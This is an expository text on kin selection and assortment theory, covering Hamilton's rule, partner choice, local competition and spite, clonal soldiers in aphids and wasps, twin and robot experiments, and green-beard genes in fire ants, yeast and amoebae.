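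Positive and negative correlation also have different limits when r is calculated by counting pairs. In any population, individuals can all pair with their own type, so r can always reach 1. But if only 10% of a population are helpers, at most one non-helper in nine can have a helping partner, so r cannot fall below −1/9. This restricts the evolution of spite, which is behaviour that harms its performer in order to harm someone else more. When r is negative, a spiteful act spreads if the harm to the partner, multiplied by the size of r, exceeds the cost to the performer. The harm must therefore be more than nine times the cost for a type that makes up 10% of the population, and more than 99 times the cost for a type that makes up 1%.

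The constraint no longer applies if some individuals play more often than others. Izquierdo and colleagues give the example of a population divided 90% to 10% in which nearly everyone picks a partner of the opposite type. The common type then makes nine times as many picks as the rare type, so each rare individual is picked about nine times as often as it picks. The model stays consistent because it counts a player's payoffs only from the games that player initiates. Anyone who borrows a formula for r from a model of partner choice therefore needs to check which games the model counts.

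### Choosing a partner

If individuals can see how others behave, they can avoid defectors without knowing anything about ancestry. When observation is perfect and pairing requires mutual consent, everyone wants a cooperator, but cooperators accept only each other, so defectors are left with defectors. Then r is 1 at every frequency of cooperators. Real partner choice falls short of this because individuals can inspect only so many candidates and sometimes make mistakes.

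Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza modelled the limit on candidates. They distinguished structural assortment, which arises when different types live in different surroundings, from selective assortment, in which an individual inspects k random candidates and picks one of its own type if it can. A helper then fails to find another helper only if all k candidates are non-helpers, so h = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. A non-helper ends up with a helper only if all k candidates are helpers, so n = p<sup>k</sup>. The difference is

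r = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> − p<sup>k</sup>.

| Candidates inspected | Highest r | Share of helpers at which helping spreads (b = 2, c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 0.50 | None |
| 3 | 0.75 | 21% to 79% |
| 10 | 0.998 | 7% to 93% |

With three candidates, a population that starts above 21% helpers settles at 79%, and one that starts lower loses its helpers. Izquierdo and colleagues, who extended the model to more than two strategies, showed that inspecting more candidates widens this range but never removes either limit in a prisoner's dilemma, because a lone helper has no other helper to pick and a lone defector among helpers can pick only helpers. The model strangely assumes that defectors look for each other, even though they would earn more with a helper.

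Bergstrom's model of mistakes avoids that assumption by requiring both partners to agree. Each individual carries a label, such as a reputation, that is right with a certain probability. Apparent cooperators pair with each other, which leaves apparent defectors to pair among themselves. If labels are right with probability α for both types, r reaches its maximum of (2α − 1)² when half the population cooperates. In the helping game, this maximum exceeds 1/2 only if labels are right more than 85% of the time. At 75% accuracy, r never rises above 0.25.

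Even when labels are 90% accurate, helping spreads only while helpers make up between about 17% and 83% of the population. When helpers are rare, many apparent helpers are mislabelled defectors. When nearly everybody helps, most apparent defectors are mislabelled helpers, so the real defectors among them still have good partners.

Sobkowicz objected that a cooperator knows its own type even if its label is wrong, and has no reason to accept a partner who looks like a defector. If mislabelled cooperators refuse such partners, a defector can pair with a cooperator only if it looks like one. Universal cooperation then becomes stable if labels are reliable enough, although some cooperators go without a partner. Universal defection also remains stable, so the change helps maintain cooperation once it is established but doesn't help establish it.

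Individuals can sometimes do without labels by learning from experience whom to meet. Skyrms and the mathematician Robin Pemantle simulated players who return more often to partners with whom they have done well. Cooperators came to associate with each other as long as the network could change quickly enough. The players were in a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. Defectors in this game have little reason to pursue cooperators, unlike defectors in a prisoner's dilemma.

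### Correlated types and correlated choices

All these mechanisms affect which types meet. What the partners do once they have met is a separate matter. Van Cleve and Akçay (2012), in *Pathways to social evolution*, combined assortment with responsiveness, which they defined as the probability ρ that a player sets aside its own preferred act and copies what its partner did in the last round. In a long series of games without assortment, cooperation spreads if b/c > 1/ρ, just as it spreads if b/c > 1/r without responsiveness. With both, the condition is

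b/c > (1 + rρ)/(r + ρ).

When the recipient gains twice what the helper loses, r or ρ must exceed 1/2 to sustain helping on its own. Half-siblings, whose r is 1/4, can sustain it if ρ is above 2/7, or about 29%. But responsiveness requires one player's act to influence the other's next act, which the twin prisoner's dilemma rules out.

The correlation between an agent and her copy is different again, because it links their choices in a single game without either choice influencing the other. Assortment among types can be perfect while this correlation is zero. Suppose a generous type helps 90% of the time and a mean type 10% of the time, each individual decides by a private throw of a die, and everyone is paired with their own type. Then r between partners' types is 1. Generous individuals average 0.9 in the helping game and mean ones 0.1, so generosity spreads. But a generous individual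 who knows her own type and her partner's learns nothing about his throw from her own. He will help with probability 0.9 whatever she does, so helping is worth 0.8 to her and defecting 1.8, and even an EDT agent defects.

An agent can also have reason to help under EDT when selection would not favor helping. Suppose someone duplicates one agent in a large population that otherwise pairs at random, and has her play against the duplicate. She can be almost certain that the two of them will choose alike, so under EDT she should help. But assortment across the population is still practically zero, so a type that helped everyone it met would die out.

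## Clones and close relatives: when they help and when they compete

Members of a clone have a relatedness of 1, so by Hamilton's rule they should help each other whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Some insect clones contain individuals that never reproduce and spend their lives defending the rest. But many clones have no such defenders, and in some species close relatives kill each other. This is in large part because relatives often compete for the same food, mates or places to breed.

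### Soldiers in aphids and wasps

Female aphids can produce daughters without mating, and each daughter is a genetic copy of her mother. In a few species, some of these daughters become soldiers. One such species, *Pemphigus spyrothecae*, lives in galls, hollow swellings on its host plant. *Specialised placement of morphs within the gall of the social aphid* reports that the soldiers gather around the gall's opening, where they defend, clean and repair it. The adults that will reproduce or emigrate stay at the far end, which is probably the safest place.

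According to *Ecological correlates of sociality in Pemphigus aphids*, social life has evolved at least 17 separate times in aphids, compared with once in ants and fewer than 11 times in wasps and bees. Yet only about 1% of aphid species are social, although clonal reproduction is typical of the whole group. A relatedness of 1 therefore doesn't guarantee soldiers. It reduces Hamilton's rule to b > c, so a soldier that gives up ten daughters must still enable the rest of her clone to produce more than ten extra. Whether she can do so depends on the enemies her colony faces. In the Japanese aphid *Ceratovacuna japonica*, soldiers defend their colonies better in some places than in others nearby. *Positive geographic correlation between soldiers' weapon size and defensive prowess* attributes this mainly to differences in predation, since the drawbacks of large weapons may outweigh their benefits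 where predators are few.

Some aphid colonies contain more than one clone. *Self and non-self recognition affects clonal reproduction and competition* notes that different clones often share a plant, and that this mixing can hinder the evolution of soldiers. If a soldier can't tell her own clone from the others, and those others are unrelated to hers, her average relatedness to the aphids she defends is roughly her clone's share of the colony. With the payoffs of the helping game, selection favours defence only if that share is above one half.

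A similar division of labour exists in *Copidosoma floridanum*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in moth eggs. The wasp's embryos develop inside the caterpillar. A single wasp egg can divide into more than 2,000 genetically identical individuals, according to *Long-read genome assembly of the Japanese parasitic wasp Copidosoma floridanum*. Most become adult wasps, but some become soldiers with large jaws, which never reproduce and die once their siblings have eaten the caterpillar.

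A caterpillar often contains more than one clone, because a mother commonly lays one male and one female egg in the same host, and other females may add their own. To find out which embryos the soldiers attack, biologists injected a second mass of embryos, labelled with fluorescent dye, into caterpillars that already held a female clone. A day later they checked the soldiers' guts for the dye.

| Injected tissue | Caterpillars in which soldiers attacked it |
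|---|---|
| Tissue from another caterpillar (control) | 7% |
| Sisters from a different egg | 12% |
| Brothers | 52% |
| Unrelated females from the same state | 68% |
| Unrelated females from a distant state | 76% |
| Unrelated males | 77% |

In a second experiment, the biologists starved some of the caterpillars, which cut the number of adult wasps each could support from about 1,200 to fewer than 500. The soldiers still attacked each kind of intruder about as often as before, so they were evidently responding to kinship rather than to the food shortage. Gardner, Hardy and colleagues (2007), in *Spiteful Soldiers and Sex Ratio Conflict in Polyembryonic Parasitoid Wasps*, report that the cue appears to be a membrane around each larva, because attacks no longer varied with relatedness once experimenters removed it.

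A later experiment gave the opposite result. In *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp*, Dunn, Dunn and colleagues (2014) mated females with males from either their own strain or a laboratory strain, to vary how closely the broods were related to embryos of the opposite sex. They put one soldier in a dish with such embryos and watched for an hour. In 244 such trials, soldiers of both sexes attacked closer relatives more often. Dunn and colleagues suggest that low relatedness may be a sign that mates are scarce, which would make embryos of the opposite sex worth sparing. They also suggest that the attacks may be a side effect of how soldiers recognise other species, because the experiment used late-emerging soldiers, which specialise in fighting those species.

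This experiment counts against a simple rule that soldiers attack less as relatedness rises. It doesn't overturn the earlier finding that soldiers spare their sisters, because it compared brothers and sisters of two degrees of relatedness in a dish, while the earlier experiments compared sisters with brothers and strangers inside a living host.

### Human twins in a prisoner's dilemma

Identical twins are the closest human equivalent of a clone. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins, aged 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma. Both the frequency of cooperation and its continuity over time were associated with the type of twin, in line with Segal and Hershberger's hypothesis that closer relatives cooperate more.

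This agrees with kin selection, since relatedness is 1 for identical twins and 1/2 for fraternal twins, but there are other explanations. Identical twins often have more similar upbringings than fraternal twins and may be closer friends, and Segal and Hershberger considered social closeness and similarity in IQ as possible causes. Repeated play could also explain the result, because a player who expects her partner to answer defection with defection has a selfish reason to cooperate, and identical twins may be better at anticipating each other's responses. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, neither player can respond to the other's choice.

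A later study, *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins*, dealt with part of the problem by comparing 53 identical pairs and 85 fraternal pairs with 42 pairs of "virtual twins", unrelated siblings of the same age. Fraternal and virtual twins both grow up as same-age siblings, so a difference between them is more likely to be genetic. Identical twins may still receive more similar treatment than either. The children had to agree on answers without discussing them, a task in which neither could gain by defecting.

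### Robots whose relatedness was known

The benefits and costs of helping are hard to measure in animals and people. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) avoided this problem in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* by breeding simulated robots, for which they could choose the benefit, the cost and the relatedness. Eight robots at a time pushed food items towards a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep it and receive a reward of c, or share it, in which case the other seven robots split a reward of b. Each robot's 33 genes set the strengths of the 33 connections in a small neural network, which controlled how the robot moved and whether it shared.

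Each population had 200 groups of eight. The experimenters set relatedness by varying how many copies of the same robot were in each group. Eight copies of one robot gave a relatedness of 1. Seven copies of one robot and one of another gave 0.75, because a robot chosen at random is one of the seven with probability 7/8, and a random groupmate is then its clone with probability 6/7. The experimenters ran 20 populations for 500 generations under each combination of five levels of relatedness and five ratios of cost to benefit.

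The robots evolved to share most of their food in every combination where r was above c/b, the threshold in Hamilton's rule, and to keep most of it where r was below c/b. In the four combinations where r and c/b were nominally equal, selection should have been neutral, and the proportion of food shared did not differ significantly from its starting value of one half. Individual populations in these combinations drifted in different directions, with a standardised variance of 0.204, compared with less than 0.02 in the other combinations.

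The results therefore match the rule closely, but relatedness rose in steps of about 0.25, so the experiment could not have detected a small error in the threshold. For instance, groups intended to have a relatedness of 0.5 had 0.54 and still appeared neutral.

The genetics were more complicated than simple versions of the theory assume. When Waibel and colleagues introduced test mutations, more than 40% changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter, and in nearly 60% of cases a mutation's effect depended on another gene. But they deliberately kept the payoffs simple, with no bonus when two robots both shared, so the experiment did not test the situation in which the simple rule fails.

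*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes a similar contrast in robots. Robots always paired with a clone evolved to help often, while those with random partners helped even less than they would have by accident.

Waibel and colleagues' design also favoured helping because they selected parents from the whole population of 1,600 robots and distributed the new robots among groups at random. A robot that received help therefore gained mostly at the expense of unrelated robots. Animals that stay near their birthplace, by contrast, live among relatives that are also their rivals.

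### How competition can cancel the benefit

In 1964, Hamilton suggested that animals might evolve to help their neighbours without being able to recognise kin. If the young don't move far, neighbours tend to be relatives. Biologists call such a population viscous. But a neighbour's extra offspring also stay nearby, where they compete with the helper's other relatives. Taylor (1992) recounts that Hamilton knew about this problem and credited a 1924 paper by J. B. S. Haldane with identifying it.

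David Wilson and two colleagues simulated a viscous population and found that the two effects seemed to cancel exactly, however far the young moved. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, worked out why. In the simplest version of the model, females reproduce asexually on a very large number of patches, with N breeding females on each. Each generation has four stages:

1. The females on a patch interact. Helping lowers the helper's number of offspring and raises her neighbours'.
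2. All the females produce many young and die.
3. Each young female stays on her patch with probability s or moves to a distant one.
4. On each patch, those that stayed and those that arrived compete for the N breeding places.

Suppose two females breed on each patch, 90% of the young stay, and a female can give up 1 unit of offspring so that her neighbour gains 2. Taylor assumes that these effects are small compared with the total number of offspring, so a unit could be a hundredth of an offspring.

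We first need R, the relatedness between two young from the same patch. Half the time they have the same mother, and are identical. Otherwise they have different mothers, both of whom grew up on the patch with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In that case, the mothers' own relatedness was R. So

R = 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.81 × R,

which gives R = 0.84. The relatedness between two neighbouring mothers is then 0.81 × 0.84 = 0.68. By the usual rule, helping should spread, because 0.68 × 2 = 1.36, which is more than the cost of 1.

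However, the neighbour has gained 2 young and the helper has lost 1, so the patch now has one more than before. The additional young female stays with probability 0.9 and then takes a place from a competitor. That competitor grew up on the same patch with probability 0.9, in which case her relatedness to the helper is 0.84. The helper's expected loss is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.68, and the full calculation is

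−1 + 1.36 − 0.68 = −0.32.

Helping therefore declines, and a larger benefit would not change this. If the neighbour received 20 instead of 2, the gain would be 13.61, but 19 additional young would cause a loss of 12.93. The total would again be −0.32.

The benefit cancels because the same factor of 0.68 applies to both the gain and the loss. The neighbour is a relative only if both mothers stayed at home, and the additional young displace a relative only if both they and their competitors stayed at home. If r is the relatedness between neighbours, the total effect is

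−c + rb − r(b − c) = −c(1 − r).

This expression does not contain b, and it is negative whenever r is less than 1. More staying at home increases the relatedness between neighbours but also the competition between them:

| Young that stay | Relatedness of neighbours | rb − c | Loss from displaced relatives | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | −0.71 | 0.14 | −0.86 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.68 | −0.32 |
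| 99% | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

In Taylor's own version, everyone on the patch shares the benefit, including the helper. He found that helping spreads only if b/N > c, so the helper's own share of the benefit must exceed her cost. The same condition holds for sexual species, whether or not their males develop from unfertilised eggs.

The result depends on when the animals help each other. If the young help one another before they disperse, selection can favour real sacrifices, because many of those who benefit will go on to compete with strangers. If two mothers on a patch have 100 young each, Taylor's condition requires the total benefit to be more than twice what the helper gives up. Selection can then favour helping even though all 200 young share the benefit and the helper gets back only about a hundredth of what she gave up. The soldiers of *Copidosoma* defend their siblings at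 this stage, before the adult females fly away to find new hosts.

The exact cancellation also depends on how evenly the breeders reproduce. If a few females produce most of the young, neighbours are more closely related than you would expect from their number, and helping can spread.

Queller kept Hamilton's rule by changing how relatedness is measured. In *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994), he proposed comparing the recipient with local competitors instead of the whole population. In the example, the neighbour's relatedness to the helper is 0.68, and each additional offspring causes an equal loss of 0.68 among the helper's relatives, so relatedness is zero on Queller's measure.

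### Fig wasps and bacteria

The scale of competition can be anywhere between fully global, as it was for the robots, and fully local. Steven Frank introduced a number, a, for the proportion of competition that is local. Helping adds b − c offspring to the neighbourhood, and a proportion a of them displace neighbours whose relatedness to the helper is r. Helping therefore spreads when

r[b − a(b − c)] > c.

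With the payoffs of the helping game, selection favors helping only if relatedness, r, exceeds 1/(2 − a), where a is the share of competition that is local. The threshold is 0.5 if all competition is global and 0.67 if half of it is local. If all of it is local, r would have to exceed 1, which is impossible.

Some male fig wasps come close to this extreme. They have no wings and mate inside the fig where they developed, so they compete for mates only with other males in the same fig. In some species they have armoured bodies and jaws that can cut a rival in half. Hamilton expected less fighting in species where the rivals are more often brothers. But West, Pen and Griffin, in *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives*, explain that a male should gain nothing by sparing a brother here, because any mating the brother gains is lost by another male who is, on average, just as closely related.

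Biologists tested whether related males fight less in 25 species of fig wasp. They scored males' injuries from 0 to 8, where a lost antenna counted as half a point and a severed head as 8. After allowing for the species' shared ancestry, they found no significant relationship between injury and relatedness, which explained only 6% of the variation. Injuries were more severe in species with few females per fig, where each mating matters more, and the number of females explained 28% of the variation.

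This fits the theory, but the test used only 16 independent comparisons, so it could have missed a weak effect of kinship. The biologists also inferred relatedness from sex ratios instead of measuring it genetically. *Fighting in fig wasps*, by Cook, Reuter and colleagues, lists other reasons why kinship might not prevent lethal fighting. For example, brothers may seldom occur in the same fig, or males may be unable to recognise them.

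The sex ratios of such species provide stronger evidence. When N mothers lay their eggs in one place, and their sons compete there for mates while only the daughters leave, selection favours a proportion of sons equal to (N − 1)/2N. Two mothers should produce 25% sons, and a large number should produce close to 50%. A lone mother should have just enough sons to mate with her daughters, because any more would only compete with their brothers. West and colleagues report that many insects, mites and other organisms follow this pattern. The bias towards daughters is weaker in species where some males leave to mate elsewhere, as the theory predicts when competition is less local.

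In most wild populations, the amount of dispersal affects both relatedness and competition, so the two are hard to separate. Biologists varied them independently in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Normal cells, the cooperators, release iron-collecting molecules that any nearby cell can use. Mutant cells, the cheats, save resources by using other cells' molecules instead of making their own. Cooperators form green colonies and cheats form white ones, so the experimenters could count each type.

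Each population started with equal numbers of cooperators and cheats, divided among 12 tubes. The experimenters started each tube with one clone for high relatedness and two for low relatedness. To make competition global, they mixed the contents of all the tubes before choosing colonies for the next round, so a productive tube contributed more. To make it local, they took equal numbers from every tube. They ran four populations under each of the four combinations, for about 42 generations.

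Cooperators did better with high relatedness and with global competition, but they increased significantly only when they had both. Relatedness mattered less when competition was local because cooperators could not benefit as much from growing better. For example, when each tube contains one clone, the cooperators' tubes grow better, but they cannot gain from this if every tube contributes the same number of colonies. Together, relatedness, the scale of competition and the interaction between them explained 94% of the variation in the final share of cooperators.

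### Closed groups and the evolution of harm

Relatedness is negative if individuals compete only within a closed group. Suppose that k members of a group of n are helpers, and that partners are chosen at random, with nobody paired with itself. A helper has k − 1 other helpers among its n − 1 possible partners. A non-helper has k. The probabilities of having a helping partner are therefore

- for a helper, h = (k − 1)/(n − 1);
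- for a non-helper, n<sub>h</sub> = k/(n − 1).

Relatedness within the group is the difference between them:

r = −1/(n − 1).

Helpers do worse than non-helpers by c + b/(n − 1), where c is the cost of helping, b is the benefit and n is the group size, so helping declines whatever the benefit. If c is 1 and b is 2, then in a group of two with one helper, the helper's payoff is −1 and the non-helper's is 2, a difference of 3. In a group of ten, the average difference is 1.22. The difference approaches 1, the cost of helping, as the group gets larger.

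It does not matter how closely related the members are by the standards of the wider population. If each has relatedness q to every other member and 1 to itself, its average relatedness to the whole group is (1 + (n − 1)q)/n. Relatedness within the group is the recipient's deviation from this average, divided by the actor's own:

(q − average) / (1 − average) = −1/(n − 1).

The kinship q cancels out of the formula for relatedness when members of a group compete only with each other. Four full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2 in the wider population, but −1/3 if they compete only among themselves. The exception is a group of perfect clones, which has no differences for selection to act on. The formula also applies to non-genetic processes that reward members only for outscoring others in their group, as some methods of training AI models do.

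Because relatedness is negative, spite can spread in a closed group of n if the victim loses more than n − 1 times as much fitness as the performer. In a pair, the victim need only lose more than the performer. A larger group requires more harm because the other members also benefit from a weakened rival. Inglis, Roberts and colleagues, in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, found that local competition favoured strains that lose fitness by harming others. They used the same species of bacterium that others had used to study cooperation.

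The soldiers of *Copidosoma* may be another example. When a host contains a male and a female clone, the female soldiers kill many of their brothers. Gardner and colleagues modelled when selection would favour this. Suppose that a brood is half male and that all the males leave to mate elsewhere. A female soldier's clone-sister then counts as 1 in her inclusive fitness and a brother as 1/4, so the average member of the brood counts as 5/8. By becoming a soldier and killing m brothers, she loses 1 for her reproduction and m/4 for theirs. But their deaths and her sterility leave food for others. If the rest of the brood can use all of it, she gains (m + 1) × 5/8, and selection favours becoming a soldier if she kills more than one brother. If they can use only half, she must kill more than 11, and if they can use less than 40%, selection never favours it.

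The model also predicts which sex should produce more soldiers. Most should be male if soldiers mainly defend the whole brood against other species, and female if they mainly fight over the sex ratio. In *Copidosoma* they are nearly all female, and their attacks can leave a brood with as few as 10% males. Gardner and colleagues therefore concluded that the soldiers' main role is to kill brothers. They add that biologists can describe the killing equally well as spite towards the brothers or as altruism towards the sisters who eat the food.

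The brothers' clone may even benefit from the killing. *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive* presents a model in which the best outcome for both sexes is the death of about 94–98% of the males, because the few survivors can fertilise all their sisters and the dead no longer compete with them. Gardner and colleagues likewise found no conflict between brothers and sisters if all mating takes place within the brood. Conflict appears when males can find mates elsewhere and grows as those opportunities increase.

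## Green-beard genes: definition and known examples

Clones share all their genes, but whether helping spreads depends only on the genes that affect helping. Two strangers with the same gene for helping are as alike as identical twins at that place in the genome, though this matters only if they can find each other. A green-beard gene makes such helping possible by giving its bearers a marker, making them recognise the marker in others, and making them help whoever has it.

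### From Hamilton's supergene to Dawkins's beard

Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, came to the idea by asking how precisely animals could direct their help. Sibling nestlings are all equally related by pedigree, but only some have inherited any particular gene. A nestling that could tell which siblings carried the gene for helping could avoid wasting help on the others.

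Hamilton admitted that this "may sound improbable". It would take at least "something like a supergene", a set of genes that pass to offspring as a unit and affect a visible feature, the perception of that feature, and the response to it. But he thought the same objection applied to assortative mating, in which animals choose mates like themselves, and which has evolved many times. He added that an animal could use the same ability to direct harm at those unlike itself.

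The name comes from *The Selfish Gene* (1976), in which Richard Dawkins imagined a gene that made people grow green beards and be kind to anyone else with one. Gardner explains in *The greenbeard effect* that Hamilton mainly wanted to show that kin selection depends on genetic similarity and not on family ties as such. Hamilton may never have expected anyone to find a real example.

The marker and the helping must pass to offspring together. Suppose their genes are on different chromosomes, and at first everyone with the marker also helps. If mating is random and there is no selection, the statistical association between the two genes halves every generation, so about 3% of it remains after five. By then, a partner with the marker is hardly more likely to help than anyone else, and helping declines as it does under random pairing. Individuals that have the marker but do not help are called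 false beards.

The genes need not be close together on the genome if something else keeps them associated. In side-blotched lizards, males with blue throats recognise each other and pair up to guard their mates, although the colour and the cooperation depend on genes at separate locations. Gardner and West (2009), in *Greenbeards*, attribute the lasting association to strong selection for the combination.

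### How green beards differ from kin recognition

Many animals favor others that look or smell like themselves. Dawkins called this the armpit effect, and it is easy to confuse with a green-beard effect because both involve a marker. But a familiar smell is evidence of shared ancestry, and relatives resemble each other across the whole genome, so the gene for helping can be anywhere in it. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2 at every gene. Two unrelated carriers of a green-beard gene have a relatedness of 1 at that gene and at any others closely linked to it, and about 0 everywhere else.

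Microbiologists sometimes call green-beard recognition "kind recognition" to distinguish it from kin recognition. According to *The effect of cooperator recognition on competition among clones*, kind recognition is more common than kin recognition in microbes.

### Four kinds of green beard

Dawkins described a gene that helps others that carry it, but Gardner and West point out that a gene can also spread by harming those that do not. They also distinguish carriers that act only when they recognise the right partner from carriers that always act, but in a way that affects only those with the gene or only those without it. For example, the bacterium *Agrobacterium* can carry a ring of DNA that makes plants produce a food only bacteria with that DNA can digest. Other bacteria release toxins to which carriers of the toxin gene are immune.

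Suppose that a share p of a large, well-mixed population are green beards. A green beard that helps only those it recognizes as green beards meets one with probability p, and then bears a cost c to give a benefit b. The recipient always carries the gene, so relatedness is 1 and the total effect is pb − pc. The gene therefore spreads whenever b > c.

In the helping game, two green beards paired together get 1 each, and players in any other pair get 0, so the payoffs of −1 for a lone helper and 2 for a lone defector never occur. If 10% of the population are green beards and pairs form at random, green beards average 2.1 offspring and everyone else averages 2. After one generation, the green beards' share rises to 10.4%. Under the same conditions, the share of indiscriminate helpers fell to 5.7%.

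For green beards that do harm, relatedness to the victims is negative. A bearer's average relatedness to the whole population is zero, so if it has relatedness 1 to other bearers and r to non-bearers,

p × 1 + (1 − p) × r = 0, and therefore r = −p/(1 − p).

If harming costs the performer a and the victim d, the conditions for all four kinds are:

| Kind | Spreads when | Share needed if the cost is 1 and the effect is 2 | Example |
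|---|---|---|---|
| Helps on recognition | b > c | Any | Amoebae that stick to cells with the same protein |
| Always helps | pb > c | Over 1/2 | *Agrobacterium* |
| Harms on recognition | pd > (1 − p)a | Over 1/3 | Fire ants that kill queens |
| Always harms | pd > a | Over 1/2 | Bacteria with toxins |

Only the kind of green-beard gene that helps on recognition can spread from rarity in a well-mixed population. The other three kinds can spread if their bearers live close together, because a gene that is rare overall may be common locally. In Gardner and West's model of large groups that receive one migrant each per generation, a gene that harms on recognition can invade if the harm is more than three times the cost. For the two kinds that always act, the help or harm must be more than four times the cost.

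Queller argued in 1984 that Hamilton's rule could not explain green beards, because the average relatedness between partners is zero under random pairing. Gardner and West reply that the relevant relatedness is between helpers and those they help. The earlier formula for a bonus gives the same answer if b and c are set to zero and the bonus is 1 when two green beards meet.

### Conflict with the rest of the genome

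Biologists have often described green-beard genes as outlaws. Helping reduces the fitness of the whole organism, while the individuals it helps may share only the green-beard gene. Selection would therefore seem to favour mutations elsewhere in the genome that suppress the green-beard gene.

Gardner and West tested this reasoning with a thought experiment. Everyone in a population has the green beard, and then a mutation at another gene suppresses both the marker and the helping. Carriers of the mutation no longer give up fitness by helping, but nobody helps them either, so their payoff in the helping game falls from 1 to 0. Selection therefore removes the mutation. A mutation that suppresses only the helping does spread, but it would also spread if it arose in the green-beard gene itself. For both mutations, selection acts in the same direction throughout the genome.

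In *Are greenbeards intragenomic outlaws?* (2011), Biernaskie, West and Gardner modelled whether a green-beard gene conflicts with the rest of the genome and found that it depends on who interacts with whom. In many cases there is no conflict, but there can be when partners are relatives. Suppose that full siblings interact, and that helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. A sibling without the marker has no copy of the green-beard gene, so selection on that gene favours refusing to help. But relatedness to that sibling at unlinked genes is 1/2, and half of 3 is more than 1, so selection on those genes favours restoring the help.

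### Fire ants that kill queens

The red fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*, has a harmful green beard. Some of its colonies have many queens, and all the egg-laying queens in these colonies carry two versions, B and b, of the gene *Gp-9*. Keller and Ross (1998), in *Selfish genes*, studied why. They kept young queens away from older ones for three days so that the young queens would start to mature, then returned them to their home colonies and watched each queen for five minutes.

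| Queen's versions of *Gp-9* | Attacked at 7–10 days old | Attacked at 11–14 days old |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 61% of 90 | 91% of 11 |
| Bb | None of 275 | None of 327 |
| bb | None of 5 | None of 11 |

In a separate test, Keller and Ross let 50 attacks continue, and every queen died within 15 minutes.

Workers with the b version did most of the attacking. They made up 79% of the workers around attacked queens and 66% of those around queens that were left alone. The ants packed so tightly around a victim that Keller and Ross could not separate attackers from bystanders, so the true difference may be larger, and they could not establish whether only workers with b attack. Workers with b were no more common than expected among ants attacking another species, so they are not simply more aggressive.

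The marker is chemical. Keller and Ross rubbed ten workers against BB queens and ten against Bb queens. Nestmates killed four of the first group and none of the second. Zeng later identified the marker in *Chemical and Behavioral Regulation of Colony Social Organization in Fire Ants* as a group of hydrocarbons on the bodies of queens that carry the b variant.

*Gp-9* itself may not cause any of this. It lies in a block of DNA that rarely recombines with the alternative version and, according to *Simple inheritance, complex regulation*, contains more than 400 protein-coding genes. The block closely resembles Hamilton's supergene. It cannot completely replace the alternative version, because females with two copies of the block usually die young.

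The block also spreads in ways other than the killing. Hettesheimer, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased social chromosome transmission in males of the fire ant Solenopsis invicta*, found it in over 83% of fertile males from colonies with many queens, rather than the expected 50%. They saw no sign that workers selectively kill males without it, and the imbalance was already present in pupae. Female larvae with the block are also more likely to become queens.

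Fire ants are a poor match for the twin prisoner's dilemma. The worker is sterile and the queen lays eggs, so they do not face the same choice. The worker helps the queen only by killing her rivals, and the queen does not have to recognise the worker or do anything in return.

### Yeast cells that stick together

In baker's yeast, a single gene, *FLO1*, makes thousands of cells stick together in clumps. Smukalla, Caldara and colleagues (2008), in *FLO1 Is a Variable Green Beard Gene that Drives Biofilm-like Cooperation*, altered a laboratory strain in which the gene is inactive so that they could switch it on. The cells then formed clumps 5 to 8 millimetres wide. About twice as many clumped cells as loose ones survived exposure to ethanol, and more than 100 times as many survived hydrogen peroxide or an antifungal drug. Clumping did not significantly affect survival after freezing and slightly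 reduced it after heating.

To see where the protection came from, Smukalla and colleagues soaked clumps in ethanol or the drug, sliced them, and stained the dead cells blue. Only cells at the edge had died, and the band of dead cells widened with longer exposure. The Harvard Gazette's *A single gene leads yeast cells to cooperate against threats* (2008) describes the outer cells as altruists that sacrifice themselves for those inside. Clumping also slows the growth of the inner cells.

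Cells with active *FLO1* stick mainly to each other, even if the rest of their genomes differ. The protein attaches to sugar chains that are also present on cells without it, so a non-carrier can sometimes get into a clump. Carriers may stick mainly to each other because two carriers can each bind the other, while in a mixed pair only the carrier can bind.

A gene with similar effects evolved separately in fission yeast, which is only distantly related to baker's yeast. Wu and Han (2026), in *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, compared cells that lacked this gene, *gsf2*, with cells in which they could switch it on. Carriers grew more slowly in ordinary conditions but faster in acetic acid, where clumping protected them. After 36 hours in an equal mixture of the two types, carriers made up more than 80% of the clumped cells and less than 20% of the loose cells. The strains were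 otherwise nearly identical, so differences elsewhere in the genome cannot explain the sorting.

The sorting was imperfect, and the non-carriers reduced the growth of the carriers they were mixed with. But when Wu and Han started with one non-carrier for every 100 carriers, the share of non-carriers stayed at about 1% in ordinary conditions and fell in acid.

The yeast example is closer than the fire ant example to a twin recognising its twin, because both cells have the same role and each binds the other. But the proteins of both yeasts bind common sugars rather than copies of themselves, so the partners match only approximately.

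### Social amoebae

*Dictyostelium discoideum* lives in soil as separate cells until food runs out. The cells then gather into a small tower. About 80% become spores, and the rest die forming the stalk that holds the spores up. A stalk cell's death helps spread its genes only if the spores above it carry the same genes, and a tower can contain several strains.

One green beard in this species is *csaA*, a single gene for a surface protein that binds to the same protein on other cells. Cells with this protein pull each other into the streams that form the tower, and cells without it tend to be left out. The protein is the marker, the means of recognition and part of the cooperative act.

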